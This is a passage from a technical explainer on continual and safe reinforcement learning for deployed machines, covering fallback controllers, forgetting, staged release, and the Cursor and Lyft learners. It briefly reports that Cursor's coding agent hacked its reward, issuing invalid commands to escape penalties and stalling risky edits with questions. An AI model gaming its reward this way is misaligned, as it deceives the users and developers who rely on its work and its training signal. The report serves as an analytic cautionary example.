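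In one task, the robot had to cross about 30 metres of forest with trees, hollows and holes hidden under leaves. Cai and colleagues report that within tens of trips it moved more smoothly and reached the goal faster than the fallback alone. In a harder task on a forest path, the learner controlled the body's acceleration directly from visual input. They compared four methods over 20 consecutive trips each, with learning switched on:

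| Method | Falls | Collisions | Trips into impassable ground | Completed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CogRun | 0 | 0 | 1 | 19 |
| Real-DRL | 7 | 2 | 1 | 10 |
| Model predictive shielding | 6 | 4 | 0 | 10 |
| Runtime Learning Machine | 6 | 3 | 0 | 11 |

The published table gives "118/20" completed trips for the last method, but the other counts in that row imply 11. The difference between CogRun and the others is large, and it was measured on real ground while the robot's own computer did the learning. Twenty trips are still far too few to show that falls are rare. The team also ran the comparison itself, though two of its three members had also developed Real-DRL and so knew that method well.

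A separate test on a simulated off-road vehicle suggests that both selecting experience and blending help. Over five training runs per version, the version with selection earned more reward than the one with random replay, and the version with both selection and blending earned the most. The test ran on a powerful desktop computer, so it isn't evidence about edge devices.

### When CogRun's fallback takes over

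CogRun's switching rule gives the learner control while the state is inside the safe set, and the fallback control once the state is outside. The fallback therefore acts only after the robot has left the set it was supposed to stay in, so the rule doesn't support the claim by Cai and colleagues that CogRun strictly assures safety throughout learning. The published rule has no buffer zone, although Mao and Cai had explained a year earlier in *Real-DRL* why a fallback needs one.

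Whether the fallback can prevent a collision depends on how much room the limits leave. In the forest, the safe set required the robot to stay at least 1.2 metres from the nearest obstacle and keep its body height between 15 and 45 centimetres. A robot 1.19 metres from a tree has left the set but hasn't hit anything, so the fallback still has time to turn or stop the robot.

The cart needs up to 0.88 metres to react and stop, so a distance of 1.2 metres would be enough in front of a shelf. It would be too little if a person were walking towards the cart at 1.5 metres per second, because the two would close a gap of about 1.4 to 2 metres before the cart stopped.

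The margin against falling looks much smaller. A robot whose body height has dropped below 15 centimetres may already be falling, and the fallback would have to stop the fall. The published limits for the real robot also don't include tilt angle, so the robot could lean dangerously while its height is still within bounds.

The blending gives some earlier protection, because in the published formula the actor's own choice loses all its weight at a boundary inside the safe set, which works a little like a buffer zone. But the formula assumes limits on both sides of a central value, which suits body height better than distance to a tree. The command that replaces the actor's choice is also an average of old actions, without the fallback's guarantee. If the fallback once passed a tree on the left and once on the right, the average could lead straight into it. At the start of learning, there may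 be no old actions to average.

An early handover doesn't seem to be enough either, since Real-DRL has a buffer zone by design and its robot still fell seven times. Its fallback probably couldn't recover on that ground, perhaps because its physical model didn't match loose stones. CogRun's better record may therefore owe more to its choice of experience and its blending than to the switch. Cai and colleagues don't report how often the fallback took over, how far outside the limits the robot was when it did, or how often the robot recovered. Those figures would show whether the fallback prevented falls or the learner never came close to falling.

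## When the environment changes after deployment

Engineers set and test a policy's speed limits and fallback for the machine and building as they are at the time. When the tyres later wear, the floor gets wet or the managers want something else, a policy that passed every test can become wrong even though its parameters haven't changed.

*Test-Time Adaptation of Manipulation Policies Under Actuator Degradation* (Sagar and Senanayake, 2026) mentions a two-armed robot whose success rate fell sharply between training and a second test some weeks later. The robot's developers blamed wear in a few joints.

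### What can change

Behdin, Roice and Mesbahi (2026), in *Position*, identify four sources of non-stationarity after deployment. For the warehouse cart, they might look like this:

| Kind of change | Example | Does more learning help? |
|---|---|---|
| In the environment's dynamics | The tyres wear, or rain makes the floor near the dock slippery | Yes, if the reward is still right |
| Caused by the agent's own actions | Workers notice that the cart always stops for them and start stepping out in front of it | Partly, because each new policy changes their behaviour again |
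| In the goals | The warehouse begins to store glass, so a bump matters more | Not until somebody changes the reward |
| Situations never met before | A pallet collapses and blocks half the aisle | Only after the cart has met one |

Behdin and colleagues warn that an agent may treat rare disasters as impossible. An accident that happens on average once in 10,000 hours of driving has only an 18% chance of happening in the first 2,000 hours, which is about a year of day shifts. Most carts would therefore finish their first year without experiencing one.

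*In-Context Reinforcement Learning under Non-Stationarity* (Run and Ding, 2026) also covers how a change unfolds and how much of it the agent can observe. New shelving appears abruptly, and the cart's laser scanner can detect it. Tyre wear is gradual, and no sensor on the cart measures it. Foot traffic changes in the same way every evening when the night shift starts, so the cart would benefit from using its experience from the night before.

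### Worn tyres and slow averages

Suppose the contact sensor now catches every contact, each delivery earns 1 and each contact costs 5. The invented figures per hour are:

| | Deliveries | Contacts | Worth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast, new tyres | 12 | 0.2 | 11 |
| Fast, worn tyres | 12 | 1 | 7 |
| Slow | 9 | 0 | 9 |

The cart should drive fast on new tyres and slowly on worn ones. It estimates the worth of fast driving from its hourly results:

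new estimate = old estimate + step size × (this hour's result − old estimate)

The estimate is 11 when the tyres wear out. If every hour after that brings exactly the expected 7, a step size of 0.1 gives an estimate of 7 + 4 × 0.9ⁿ after n hours. The estimate is 9.13 after six hours and 8.91 after seven, so the cart switches to slow driving after seven hours and about seven contacts.

A plain average of all past results reacts far more slowly. After 1,000 hours on new tyres and n hours on worn ones, the average is (11,000 + 7n) / (1,000 + n), which drops below 9 only when n exceeds 1,000. By then the cart has made about 1,000 contacts. Taking a plain average is equivalent to using a step size that shrinks with every result, which is the kind of step size the convergence proof for Q-learning requires.

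A large step size makes the estimate too sensitive to chance. Even on new tyres, an hour with one contact brings only 12 − 5 = 7. With a step size of 0.7, one such hour pulls the estimate below 9, whether it stood at 11 or at 12. About 18% of hours on new tyres include a contact, so the cart has roughly an 80% chance of needlessly abandoning fast driving during its first eight-hour shift. With a step size of 0.1, the estimate varies around 11 with a standard deviation of about 0.5 and seldom falls below 9 by chance.

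Once the cart has stopped driving fast, it collects no new results for fast driving, so that estimate stays at 8.91. If a mechanic then fits new tyres, fast driving is worth 11 again, but the estimate doesn't change, and the cart earns 2 an hour less than it could for as long as it runs.

Exploration would reveal the new tyres, but it would cause contacts and take time. If the cart drives fast in one hour out of twenty, 200 hours on worn tyres include ten fast hours, with about ten contacts, and the estimate falls to 7.67. After the mechanic's visit, the estimate needs five fast hours to rise above 9, which takes about 100 hours at that rate. It would be much quicker, and avoid the contacts caused by exploration, if the mechanic pressed a button to record the new tyres in the software.

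### When the reward goes out of date

Learning could correct the cart's behaviour on worn tyres because the reward still measured the right thing, but it can't correct behaviour when the reward has become wrong.

If the warehouse begins to store glass, the true penalty for a contact may rise from 5 to 20. Fast driving on new tyres is then worth 12 − 20 × 0.2 = 8, less than slow driving, but the reward function still gives it 11. The reward was an adequate proxy in training, and nothing about the cart has changed since. Further learning won't correct this error, because it will only make the cart's estimate of 11 more precise.

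Wear can also make the reward inaccurate. If the contact sensor ages along with the tyres until it reports only one contact in four, fast driving on worn tyres appears to earn 12 − 5 × 0.25 = 10.75, almost the same as the 11 it earned when everything was new. The cart keeps driving fast, and neither its reward nor its value estimates show much sign of trouble.

Safety limits go out of date in the same way. Tomashevskiy (2026), in *Safe Continual Reinforcement Learning under Nonstationarity via Adaptive Safety Constraints*, separates two failures: the agent may obey a limit that no longer means safety, or the right limit may arrive too late. To anticipate the delay, the proposed method computes

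ratio = speed of adaptation that the forecast change requires / speed at which the agent can adapt

The limits are tightened in advance when the ratio of adjustment time to the time the change takes is above 1. If the floor gets wet in ten minutes and the cart needs seven hours to adjust, the ratio is 42, so the cart should slow down when rain is forecast rather than wait for its estimate to fall.

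The method also spreads any remaining allowance of unsafe events over the time left. If a cart is allowed four contacts in an eight-hour shift and makes three in the first two hours, it has one left for the other six, so its limit drops from 0.5 contacts an hour to about 0.17. This is a sensible fix for a cap on the average rate of unsafe events, which otherwise permits a bad hour as long as later hours make up for it.

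Tomashevskiy reports that a simulation of cars merging onto a motorway had fewer safety violations than with fixed limits, and a competitive reward. But the software read the density and aggressiveness of the traffic directly from the simulator. A real cart has to infer its conditions from its sensors, and the experiment doesn't test whether it could do so in time.

### Noticing a change

A simple change detector keeps a running score. Each hour, the cart's detector could add the number of contacts to the score, subtract 0.5, and reset the score to zero if it is negative. The 0.5 lies between the normal rate of 0.2 contacts per hour and the rate of 1 per hour that the engineers want to catch. The detector raises an alarm when the score reaches 3.

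On new tyres, the score tends to fall by 0.3 an hour, and if contacts are independent, a false alarm occurs about once in 640 hours. On worn tyres, the score tends to rise by 0.5 an hour, and the alarm comes after a little over six hours on average. That is only slightly sooner than the seven hours the estimate needs with a step size of 0.1, but the alarm can also trigger a stronger response, in which the software discards the 1,000 hours of outdated results, limits the speed at once and calls a mechanic. A higher threshold would make false alarms rarer but would also delay real ones.

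This detector still needs about six contacts to detect worn tyres, so it would be better to monitor something that changes before anyone gets hit. By the earlier figures, a cart braking from 2 metres per second stops in 0.41 metres when the friction coefficient is 0.5 and in 0.68 metres when it is 0.3. Measuring a single hard stop in an empty aisle each morning would show the difference.

The review *Self-Evolving AI for Humanoids* (2026) observes that neither domain randomisation nor online adaptation specifies when a robot should adapt, and that monitoring can supply the trigger. It describes RAPT, a system that models a robot's normal patterns of movement and flags deviations. Such a model has to stay fixed, or change very slowly, because if the software refits it every week to the latest recordings, gradual wear will always look normal.

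An alarm also doesn't identify the cause. More contacts could come from worn tyres, a wet floor or a new group of workers, and each needs a different response. Until someone knows the cause, driving slowly is the reasonable choice for the cart.

### Catastrophic forgetting

A neural network stores everything it has learned in the same weights. When the cart trains through a dry summer, each update adjusts those weights to dry floors, with no wet-floor data to preserve what it learned earlier. By autumn the cart may skid on wet floors as it did in its first week, a loss of earlier skill called catastrophic forgetting.

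In *How Reinforcement Learning Systems Fail and What to do About It* (2022), Hamadanian, Schwarzkopf and colleagues tested an agent in a simulated computer service whose workload changed from time to time. The agent decided how long to wait before sending a slow request to a second server. It learned each new workload but had to relearn earlier ones when they returned. Without safeguards, its exploration also made requests wait longer, in some cases without limit.

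Their solution has three parts. A detector identifies the current workload from features that the designers choose. A separate policy learns each workload, exploring only when that workload first appears, so training one policy can't damage another. A safety monitor hands control to a simple default policy when waiting times get too long. They also tried a single policy with a replay buffer, which reduced forgetting but was less robust, and a small amount of constant exploration, which led to poor policies.

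Separate policies suit conditions that recur and that a detector can tell apart, such as day and night shifts. They are a poor fit for tyre wear, which has no clear point at which to switch policies.

Elastic weight consolidation, or EWC, keeps a single network but makes its important weights harder to change. It adds a penalty to the training loss:

L(θ) = L_new(θ) + Σ (λ/2) × Fᵢ × (θᵢ − θᵢ*)²

L_new is the loss under the new conditions, θᵢ is a weight, θᵢ* is its value after training under the old conditions, and λ sets the strength of the protection. Fᵢ measures the weight's importance. The software estimates it from actions recorded under the old conditions. It calculates how strongly the logarithm of each action's probability responds to a small change in the weight, squares the results and averages them.

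For example, suppose a weight's old value is 0, and training on the new conditions alone would move it to 1, with a loss of ½(θ − 1)². The combined loss is lowest at θ = 1 / (1 + λF). With λ = 1, an unimportant weight with F = 0.1 moves to 0.91, while an important one with F = 9 moves only to 0.1.

EWC needs little memory. For each set of conditions, it stores two numbers per weight, which for CogRun's actor comes to about 1.5 MB, compared with 304 MB for a replay buffer of a million steps. But it protects only behaviour that appears in the recorded sample. If the sample contains no emergency stop, the weights that matter only for emergency stops get low importance scores, and later training can overwrite them.

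Networks can also have the reverse problem, loss of plasticity, in which they become less able to learn anything new after long training. One cause is units that get stuck outputting zero for every input, because their weights then receive no gradient. EWC can add to the problem because it restricts changes to more of the weights with each new set of conditions, so a cart that remembers ten floors perfectly may have little capacity left to learn an eleventh.

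### Safety and memory in one test

*Safe Continual Reinforcement Learning in Non-stationary Environments* (Coursey, Diaz-Gonzalez and colleagues, April 2026) presents a benchmark that measures reward, safety and forgetting together. In two of its three simulated environments, a running robot loses legs and gets them back, with a change every million steps. The robots are a half-cheetah, which has one front and one back leg, and a four-legged "ant". Each has a speed limit, and exceeding it counts as a cost. In the third environment, a robot arm closes a tap, pushes a button and closes a drawer, then does all three again, with a coffee mug in the way. The cost in this environment is how far the mug tilts.

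The changes Coursey and colleagues tested are severe, but they made the problem easier by signalling to the agents when a change happens and by applying the safety limits only to average cost, as in a constrained decision process.

The main proposal, Safe EWC, adds the EWC penalty to PPO and subtracts five times the cost from the reward. The table shows averages over five training runs. Forgetting is the reward an agent has lost when a condition returns, as a share of what it had gained by learning.

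| | Reward, half-cheetah | Cost, half-cheetah | Forgetting, half-cheetah | Forgetting, ant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 2,079 | 7,368 | 0.242 | 0.022 |
| PPO with EWC | 2,037 | 6,423 | 0.242 | 0.008 |
| CPO | 1,536 | 496 | 0.588 | 0.303 |
| PPO with a Lagrangian multiplier | 1,554 | 831 | 0.284 | 0.001 |
| CPPO-PID | 1,488 | 577 | 0.242 | 0.013 |
| Safe EWC | 1,631 | 393 | 0.180 | 0.051 |

Coursey and colleagues conclude that safe methods tend to forget more. Their results support this for CPO but hardly for the others. Both the ordinary Lagrangian method and CPPO-PID, which adjusts its multiplier using the current error and its rate of change, forgot less than plain PPO on the ant. On the half-cheetah, CPPO-PID forgot exactly as much as PPO, and the Lagrangian method forgot slightly more. CPO also builds on a different learning algorithm from the rest, so its forgetting may be unrelated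 to safety.

On the half-cheetah, Safe EWC had the lowest cost and, except for a replay method that barely learned to run, the least forgetting. PPO with EWC still had forgetting of 0.242, and adding a cost penalty to the reward lowered it to 0.180. Without a test of PPO with the cost penalty but no EWC, it is unclear how much EWC contributed. Safe EWC's cost varied between runs and tasks by more than its average, so its lead over CPO is uncertain. Its lead was much clearer on the ant, where its cost was 312 and the next best method's was 801.

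Coursey and colleagues also tried adding the cost to the training loss instead of subtracting it from the reward. The published results match those of PPO with EWC to the last digit, including the standard deviations. The researchers suggest that the cost term was too weak, but the exact match looks like a programming error. It would occur if the software added the recorded costs as plain numbers, because a number that doesn't depend on the weights has no effect on how training changes them.

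In the arm tasks, Safe EWC succeeded only 14% of the time, compared with 89% for PPO and 85% for CPO. Its cost was less than a quarter of PPO's, but the arm rarely reached the button, which gave it fewer chances to knock over the mug. CPPO-PID had an even lower cost and succeeded 1% of the time.

The most useful finding for a real machine is that violations rose at the start of each task across the benchmark. When the arm switched from the tap to the button, for example, CPO's cost rose sharply even though the rule about the mug had not changed, and it did so again when the button task returned. A cart should therefore slow down whenever its detector reports a change, even if the safety rules are the same.

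Coursey and colleagues also report that experience replay ran out of memory on the ant and the arm, and they count this against replay. That conclusion seems premature, because the implementation was probably at fault. The ant's observation has 105 numbers, so storing all eight million observations would take about 3.4 GB at 4 bytes per number, and their computer had 256 GB.

### Adapting a real arm

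Josifovski, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Safe Continual Domain Adaptation after Sim2Real Transfer of Reinforcement Learning Policies*, tested a similar combination on a real KUKA robot arm. They trained a policy in a randomised simulator, along with a critic that predicts costs. They then continued training on the arm with a cost limit ten times stricter, using EWC to keep the policy close to the one learned in simulation.

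In the simpler task, the arm had to reach a target and hold still, using two joints. It adapted to four targets in turn, with 100 attempts at each, and a cost arose when a joint reached its rotation limit. Josifovski and colleagues compared four ways of adapting:

| Adaptation uses | What happened |
|---|---|
| Reward only | Reward rose slightly, but the arm sped up, overshot and hit its joint limits |
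| Reward and EWC | Much the same |
| Reward and cost | Cost fell, but the policy became too specialised in the current target |
| Reward, cost and EWC | Cost fell, and performance over all the targets improved on the original policy |

EWC alone therefore didn't make adaptation safe. It kept the policy close to one that was safe on average in the simulator, while the reward still favoured speed. With the full method, the arm was also slower and sometimes avoided a target close to a joint limit.

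In the harder task of grasping a box, the success rate on the real arm rose from 20% to 60% after 100 attempts of 20 seconds each, or about 33 minutes of movement. These percentages come from five training runs and are consistent with one test grasp per run, which would mean an increase from one success to three. The method assumes that real changes fall within the range of the simulator's randomisation, and it can't detect a change by itself.

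### Adapting with most or all weights fixed

Run and Ding survey policies that adapt in context. Such a policy receives a record of recent observations, actions and rewards as part of its input, and is trained to use that record to choose better actions. Its weights never change after deployment. If the record shows three long skids, the cart's policy can brake earlier on the next approach. Rapid motor adaptation, described earlier for legged robots, works similarly but uses a much shorter record.

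This avoids catastrophic forgetting in the weights, and the device doesn't have to run a training program. But the record can go out of date. After the mechanic's visit, it still contains skids on the old tyres, and a policy that relies on them will keep braking too early. A record of 1,000 steps at 20 steps a second also covers only 50 seconds, which may not include a hard stop. Run and Ding therefore treat change detection as a test of which evidence is still valid. They add that old evidence may become useful again when old conditions return, so deleting it isn't always right.

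A policy with fixed weights may still act differently depending on the record it receives, so engineers have to test it with misleading records as well as typical ones.

Sagar and Senanayake use measurements of the motors instead. Their robot's policy stays fixed, and a small second network reads each motor's temperature, current and voltage and corrects the command:

corrected command = gain × command + shift

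The gain stays between 0.25 and 1.75 and the shift between −0.3 and 0.3, with commands running from −1 to 1. While all readings are normal, a built-in gate sets the gain to exactly 1 and the shift to 0, so the robot behaves as it did in testing.

The second network learns in simulation from an assumed model of heat and wear. If a hot motor delivers 80% of its normal movement, the network should raise a command of 0.4 to 0.5. A command of 0.9 would need to become 1.125, but the maximum is 1, so the robot sends 1 and still falls short. On a small real arm, the correction raised the number of successes in 20 trials from 15 to 17 with a hot shoulder motor, and from 14 to 17 with hot shoulder and wrist motors.

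When the simulated wear differed from the assumed model, the correction raised the average success rate from 25.6% to 31.8%, but the uncertainty range for that gain just includes zero. In one simulated task, the correction lowered the success rate from 45% to 40% under low voltage. Larger commands may heat a hot motor further, so the robot still needs a separate temperature limit.

Other methods keep learning after deployment but change only a small part added to the model. In *Taming VLAs under Robot Execution Errors* (2026), software compares each command with the movement that followed. If the robot should have moved 10 centimetres but moved only 8, the software trains the model to command 12 in similar situations. It updates only a small set of added weights, and a penalty keeps them near their starting values. *BORA* (2026) freezes a large model and trains a small network to adjust its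 actions, using the robot's own experience and human corrections. Half of each training batch comes from older data to guard against forgetting.

Limits of this kind make testing easier. If the software can only multiply the cart's speed by a factor between 0.5 and 1, engineers can test the cart at both ends of that range and at several points between. But software limited this way can't steer the cart around a collapsed pallet.

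### Should a deployed policy keep learning?

Behdin and colleagues argue that many deployed agents should never stop learning. Their argument concerns what they call measurable deployment, where the agent can't reach the best possible policy with its limited resources but still receives a reward that shows how well it is doing. They reason that the real world is more complex than any agent can represent, so no policy it can find will be the best in every situation it meets. An agent that ignores its reward therefore performs worse than it could.

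Their experiment used a simulated pendulum whose joint gradually rusted. One agent kept learning with a fixed step size of 0.1. They saved copies of its policy every 30,000 steps and ran each copy without further learning. On an ordinary pendulum, the later copies did as well as the agent that kept learning. On the rusting one, these copies got worse because they had never learned the larger forces needed to overcome the rust, while the learning agent stayed near its best performance.

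The cart's tyres show the same effect, and the experiment is a fair warning about leaving a policy unchanged for years. It is weaker evidence against fixed policies in general. The copies had not been trained on a range of friction values or given the friction as an input, though engineers could have done either. The learner also received a correct reward at every step and had nothing it could damage.

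The main objection to letting a policy update itself on the device is that a fixed policy is easier to test, since each update produces a new, untested policy. Behdin and colleagues reply that a fixed policy isn't a safe alternative, because it either degrades or needs human intervention, and both carry risks. They are right about degradation, but human intervention also gives someone a chance to test the new version, so removing it avoids a delay but also removes a safeguard.

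They reply similarly about periodic retraining, which they accept as a form of continual learning if the agent decides when to retrain. Usually, people wait until performance has fallen below some threshold, so it repeatedly drops and recovers. The harm from waiting for people to approve each update may well outweigh the benefit for a coding assistant, but on a cart, a detector can lower the speed immediately while the new policy awaits testing.

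Behdin and colleagues acknowledge that a degrading sensor can corrupt the learning signal, and they limit their claim to cases where a reward exists and can be trusted. Their commercial examples, Cursor's code suggestions and Lyft's matching of drivers to passengers, get plentiful feedback, and a single mistake seldom injures anyone. The cart with the ageing contact sensor falls outside their claim because its recorded reward is 10.75 when the true reward is 7.

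According to Grover and colleagues, most work on robots and similar machines has settled on bounded correction with a fallback and supervision, rather than open-ended relearning. Advocates of relearning would reply that a correction trained in advance can handle only changes that somebody foresaw. Behdin and colleagues make this point about policies that rely on generalisation from their training, and it applies equally to a speed factor between 0.5 and 1.

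For physical machines, the case for bounded correction seems stronger at present, mainly because neither the benchmark nor the KUKA experiments produced a learner that stays safe through a change it has to detect for itself. But a machine needn't use the same approach for everything it does. The cart could go on learning the quickest route at each hour, since its delivery counts are fairly easy to check against stock records, but its speed near people should stay within tested limits because its contact reports are harder to check.

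Within those limits, the cart could slow down by itself but need approval to speed up again. It would then respond to worn tyres without waiting for an engineer, and after the mechanic's visit, it could return to its old speed the same day by passing a braking test in an empty aisle. This works because a slow cart is usually safe. A drone that loses lift when it slows down would need a different rule.

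## Testing, releasing and monitoring a policy that can change

Before anyone lets the cart speed up again or installs a new policy, engineers need evidence that the change is safe. Tests provide less of this evidence than people tend to expect.

### What a test without failures proves

Suppose each trip has the same independent chance p of failing. The chance of n trips in a row without a failure is then (1 − p)ⁿ. The highest failure rate still compatible with such a record, at 95% confidence, is the one that makes this chance 5%:

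p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

For 20 trips the formula gives 13.9%, so CogRun's 20 forest trips without a fall are compatible with a fall on about one trip in seven. For large numbers of trips, n, the formula is close to 3/n, so showing a failure rate below 1 in 1,000 takes about 3,000 trips without a failure, or about 4,700 with one failure.

At ten trips an hour, the cart needs 38 eight-hour shifts to make 3,000 trips. The trips also have to resemble later use, because 3,000 trips on dry floors are very weak evidence about wet ones. Failures have to be counted correctly too. If the contact sensor misses three contacts in four, 3,000 trips without a reported contact only show that the true rate is below about 4 in 1,000. A simulator can run 3,000 trips quickly, but the resulting limit applies to the failure rate in the simulator.

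### What survives an update

If the cart updates its policy after every shift, each version makes at most 80 trips. If all 80 succeed, engineers can conclude only that the version's failure rate is below 3.7%. After 38 shifts without a failure, they can say that the versions so far failed on fewer than 1 in 1,000 trips on average. But the latest version made only 80 of those trips, and the version for the next shift hasn't been tested on any.

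Some evidence from the old version of a policy can still apply to the new one. If a policy always gives the same command for the same observation, engineers can run the new version on recordings of old trips. Where its commands match the old ones throughout a trip, that trip also counts as evidence for the new version. If the commands differ at some point in 100 of 3,000 trips, the other 2,900 still count, and engineers can concentrate new tests on the situations where the two versions differ. Until they run those tests, about 3% of trips are untested.

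Limiting the size of updates gives only a weak guarantee of safety, because small changes to each decision can add up over a trip. If the new policy chooses differently from the old one with probability at most α at each decision, the chance of failure over T decisions rises by at most α × T. A six-minute trip at 20 decisions a second has 7,200 decisions, so guaranteeing an increase below 1 in 1,000 with this bound requires an α below about 1 in 7 million. The PPO update that raised the probability of slow driving from 0.5 to 0.6 changes one decision in ten. Limits on physical quantities are much better at keeping earlier test results valid. For example, if no update can raise the cart's top speed, the braking tests at that speed still apply.

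Evidence about a fallback controller can also remain useful when the policy changes. Suppose engineers have made the fallback take over 3,000 times and it has never failed, so its failure rate is below about 0.1%. If a new policy needs the fallback on one trip in ten, the risk from failed takeovers is below about 0.01% a trip, even if the policy hasn't been tested over tens of thousands of trips. This holds only if the new policy hands over in the kinds of situation that engineers tested. A policy that has learned to approach shelves faster may hand over too late, so the cart should record its speed and distance at each takeover. The calculation also leaves out dangers that never trigger the fallback, such as a person the sensors miss.

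### Releasing in stages

Since no single test is enough, engineers usually expose a new policy to more risk only as evidence accumulates.

| Stage | What engineers measure | What stops the release |
|---|---|---|
| Offline evaluation | Estimated reward and cost on logged trips; behaviour in a fixed set of dangerous scenarios | Failure in a scenario that the old policy passed, or too few relevant logs to estimate the cost |
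| Running in the background | Disagreement with the active policy, longest computing delay, memory, temperature | Late commands, commands outside the limits, or unexplained disagreement near people |
| A small group of devices | Contacts, near misses, fallback takeovers, human interventions, damaged boxes | Any injury, or more events than a threshold set in advance |
| Wider release | The same figures for each site and hardware version; the share of devices still reporting | A rise at any one site, or devices that go silent |
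| Rollback | How many devices have returned to the old version, and how long it took | A failed rehearsal, which should block the release before it starts |

Offline evaluation uses data collected by an old policy to estimate how a new policy would have performed. The simplest approach, averaging the logged results of each action, can be badly biased. For example, if the old policy drove fast only in empty aisles, its fast trips involved no contact with people, so averaging makes fast driving look safe everywhere.

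Importance sampling corrects for this by giving each logged trip a weight:

weight = product over all decisions of (new policy's probability of the action / old policy's probability of it)

Offline evaluation is better for rejecting bad policies than for approving good ones, because trips logged under the old policy may carry little information about the new one. If the old policy drove fast at a junction with probability 0.1 and the new one would do so with probability 0.2, each fast junction multiplies a trip's weight by 2 and each slow one by 8/9. With 20 junctions a trip, a few trips get very large weights, and 1,000 logged trips carry about as much information as 120 trips with the new policy. With 100 junctions, they carry less information than one such trip. If the old policy never drove fast in some aisle, weighting the logged trips cannot show what would happen if the new one did.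 Any fault in the contact sensor also carries over into the estimate.

If a policy will keep learning, engineers also need to test how it learns. Behdin and colleagues recommend deliberately disturbing rewards and observations during development. For the cart, engineers could simulate a stuck contact sensor or lost messages, then check what the cart has learned a week later.

When a new policy runs in the background, it receives live observations and computes commands, but the software discards the commands. This tests the policy's timing on the real device. It can't show the consequences of the policy's actions, because the old policy still controls the device. For example, if the new policy would turn a corner ten centimetres from a shelf, the test doesn't show how it would respond to the observations from that position. Running two policies also takes more memory, which is no problem for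 CogRun's 184 KB actor but may be impossible with a 14 GB model.

A trial on a small group shows those consequences, but slowly. Suppose five carts together make 400 trips a day and the old policy causes one contact in 1,000 trips. In 25 days, engineers would expect 10 contacts from the old policy and 20 from one that is twice as dangerous. If they stop the release at 16 contacts, they wrongly stop an equally safe policy about 5% of the time and catch the dangerous one about 84% of the time. Near misses happen more often, so counting them would give an earlier answer if they predict contacts. A policy that updated itself every night would change 25 times during the trial, so engineers must either freeze it for the trial or accept that they are testing a sequence of policies.

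Rolling back a policy involves more than restoring the old network. Suppose a broken contact sensor made fast driving look safe for a week. If engineers restore last week's policy but leave that week's experience in the replay buffer, the cart will soon learn the same fault again. They have to remove that experience and restore everything else that changed with the policy, such as the scaling of its inputs. Even then, the old policy may not suit the cart if its tyres have worn since. Behdin and colleagues advise treating saved models as evolving rather than as versioned artifacts. This seems wrong for a machine that can hurt someone, because without fixed versions engineers have no tested policy to return to.

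### Cursor Tab

Two companies have described learners that they update while customers use them. Jain (2025), in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, describes a feature of the Cursor code editor that suggests a programmer's next edit. It handles over 400 million requests a day. In a simplified version of its reward, an accepted suggestion earns 0.75, a rejected one −0.25, and showing nothing earns 0. If the chance of acceptance is p, a suggestion earns on average

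0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) = p − 0.25

so the model should make a suggestion only when p is above 25%.

Cursor trains its code-suggestion model with policy gradients, which need fresh data from the current version. Releasing a version and collecting the data for the next training step takes 1.5 to 2 hours. The resulting model made 21% fewer suggestions than its predecessor, and users accepted them at a 28% higher rate. The number of accepted suggestions therefore hardly changed (0.79 × 1.28 = 1.01), but programmers saw fewer unwanted ones.

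Acceptance is also a proxy. GitHub's *The road to better completions* reports that focusing heavily on acceptance rates could favour many short, simple suggestions in its coding tool. Cursor's full reward accounts for suggestion size, but Jain doesn't give the formula. Behdin and colleagues cite the 28% as a benefit of agents that never stop learning. The figure compares a new model with an old one, so it can't show that continuing to learn beats training once on the same data.

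*Improving Composer through real-time RL* (Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, March 2026) describes a similar process for Cursor's coding agent. Producing a new version takes about five hours, and each version has to pass a set of tests before release. In a comparison on live users, the agent's edits stayed in the code 2.28% more often and dissatisfied replies from users fell by 3.13%.

The agent also learned two ways to hack its reward. The training software originally discarded any example with an invalid command, so the agent learned to avoid the penalty by issuing invalid commands on tasks it was likely to fail. It later learned to put off risky edits by asking the user questions, because it received no penalty for code it hadn't written. Monitoring showed the share of edits falling, and the team changed the reward. A cart could learn the first hack if its software discarded every trip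 with an incomplete log.

Jackson and colleagues argue that reward hacking is harder to get away with in real use because users notice it, and that each attempt amounts to a bug report. This is fair for a code editor, where the programmer can undo a bad edit, but a cart could reveal the problem by injuring someone.

### Lyft

Azagirre, Balwally and colleagues (2023), in *A Better Match for Drivers and Riders*, describe how the ride-hailing company Lyft assigns drivers to passengers. The software keeps an estimate V of what a driver at a given place and time will earn over the next few hours. After each match it makes the update

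new V(start) = V(start) + step size × [fare + discounted V(destination) − V(start)]

which has the same form as the cart's Q-learning update. While a driver waits, the estimate for that place falls. Every few seconds, the software chooses the set of matches that adds most to drivers' expected earnings. The team avoided deep neural networks for these estimates because it considered them too opaque for such a critical system.

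Lyft tested the new method with a switchback experiment, turning it on and off for everyone in a region over the course of a month. Giving the new method to only half the users wouldn't have worked, because both halves would share the same drivers, so better-placed drivers would also improve the old method's results. Azagirre and colleagues give a simplified schedule in which a random draw decides which method runs in the first hour, the other runs in the next, and the second week reverses the order. They discard data from around each switch.

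Most measures took two to three hours to settle after a switch, because drivers move only when passengers take them somewhere. Each period therefore had to last more than four hours, which allows at most 42 periods a week, compared with 168 if switching hourly. The share of requests without an available driver fell by 13%, passengers cancelled 3% less often, and five-star ratings rose by 1%. Lyft used its own models to estimate the extra revenue at over $30 million a year, and it extended the method to all its regions in 2021.

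An early version made poor matches in a nontrivial number of cases because it left out some details of the business. The later experiment is much better evidence than a before-and-after comparison. But it compared the learner with a method that didn't look ahead, so it doesn't show how much of the gain came from learning in real time. A value table retrained weekly might have produced part of the same gain.

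Carts interfere with each other in the same way, because a slow cart holds up the fast ones behind it. A warehouse could alternate between policies every half-shift and discard the data from the first few minutes after each change. A learner can also disturb other people's tests. Sébastien Martin, a Northwestern University researcher who co-wrote the Lyft paper, told Kellogg Insight that a pricing team can hardly interpret its own experiment if the matching algorithm changes at the same time.

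### From servers to edge devices

Cursor and Lyft run these learners on servers, and many of their safeguards depend on that. Cursor Tab handles 400 million requests a day, or 3,000 in less than a second, while the cart needs 38 shifts to make 3,000 trips. The two companies can see nearly every result, compare two versions under the same conditions and withdraw a faulty one within minutes. A programmer also sees each Cursor suggestion before accepting it, but the cart acts without anyone's approval.

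A cart that connects once a day loses most of this. If it installs a bad update in the morning, it may make 80 trips before anyone sees the data, and a command to restore the old version arrives just as late. The cart therefore needs some safeguards on board. It can store the last approved policy and switch back to it when takeovers exceed a limit, without contacting a server. The program that triggers the switch should be separate from the learner, or an update could disable it.

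### Many devices

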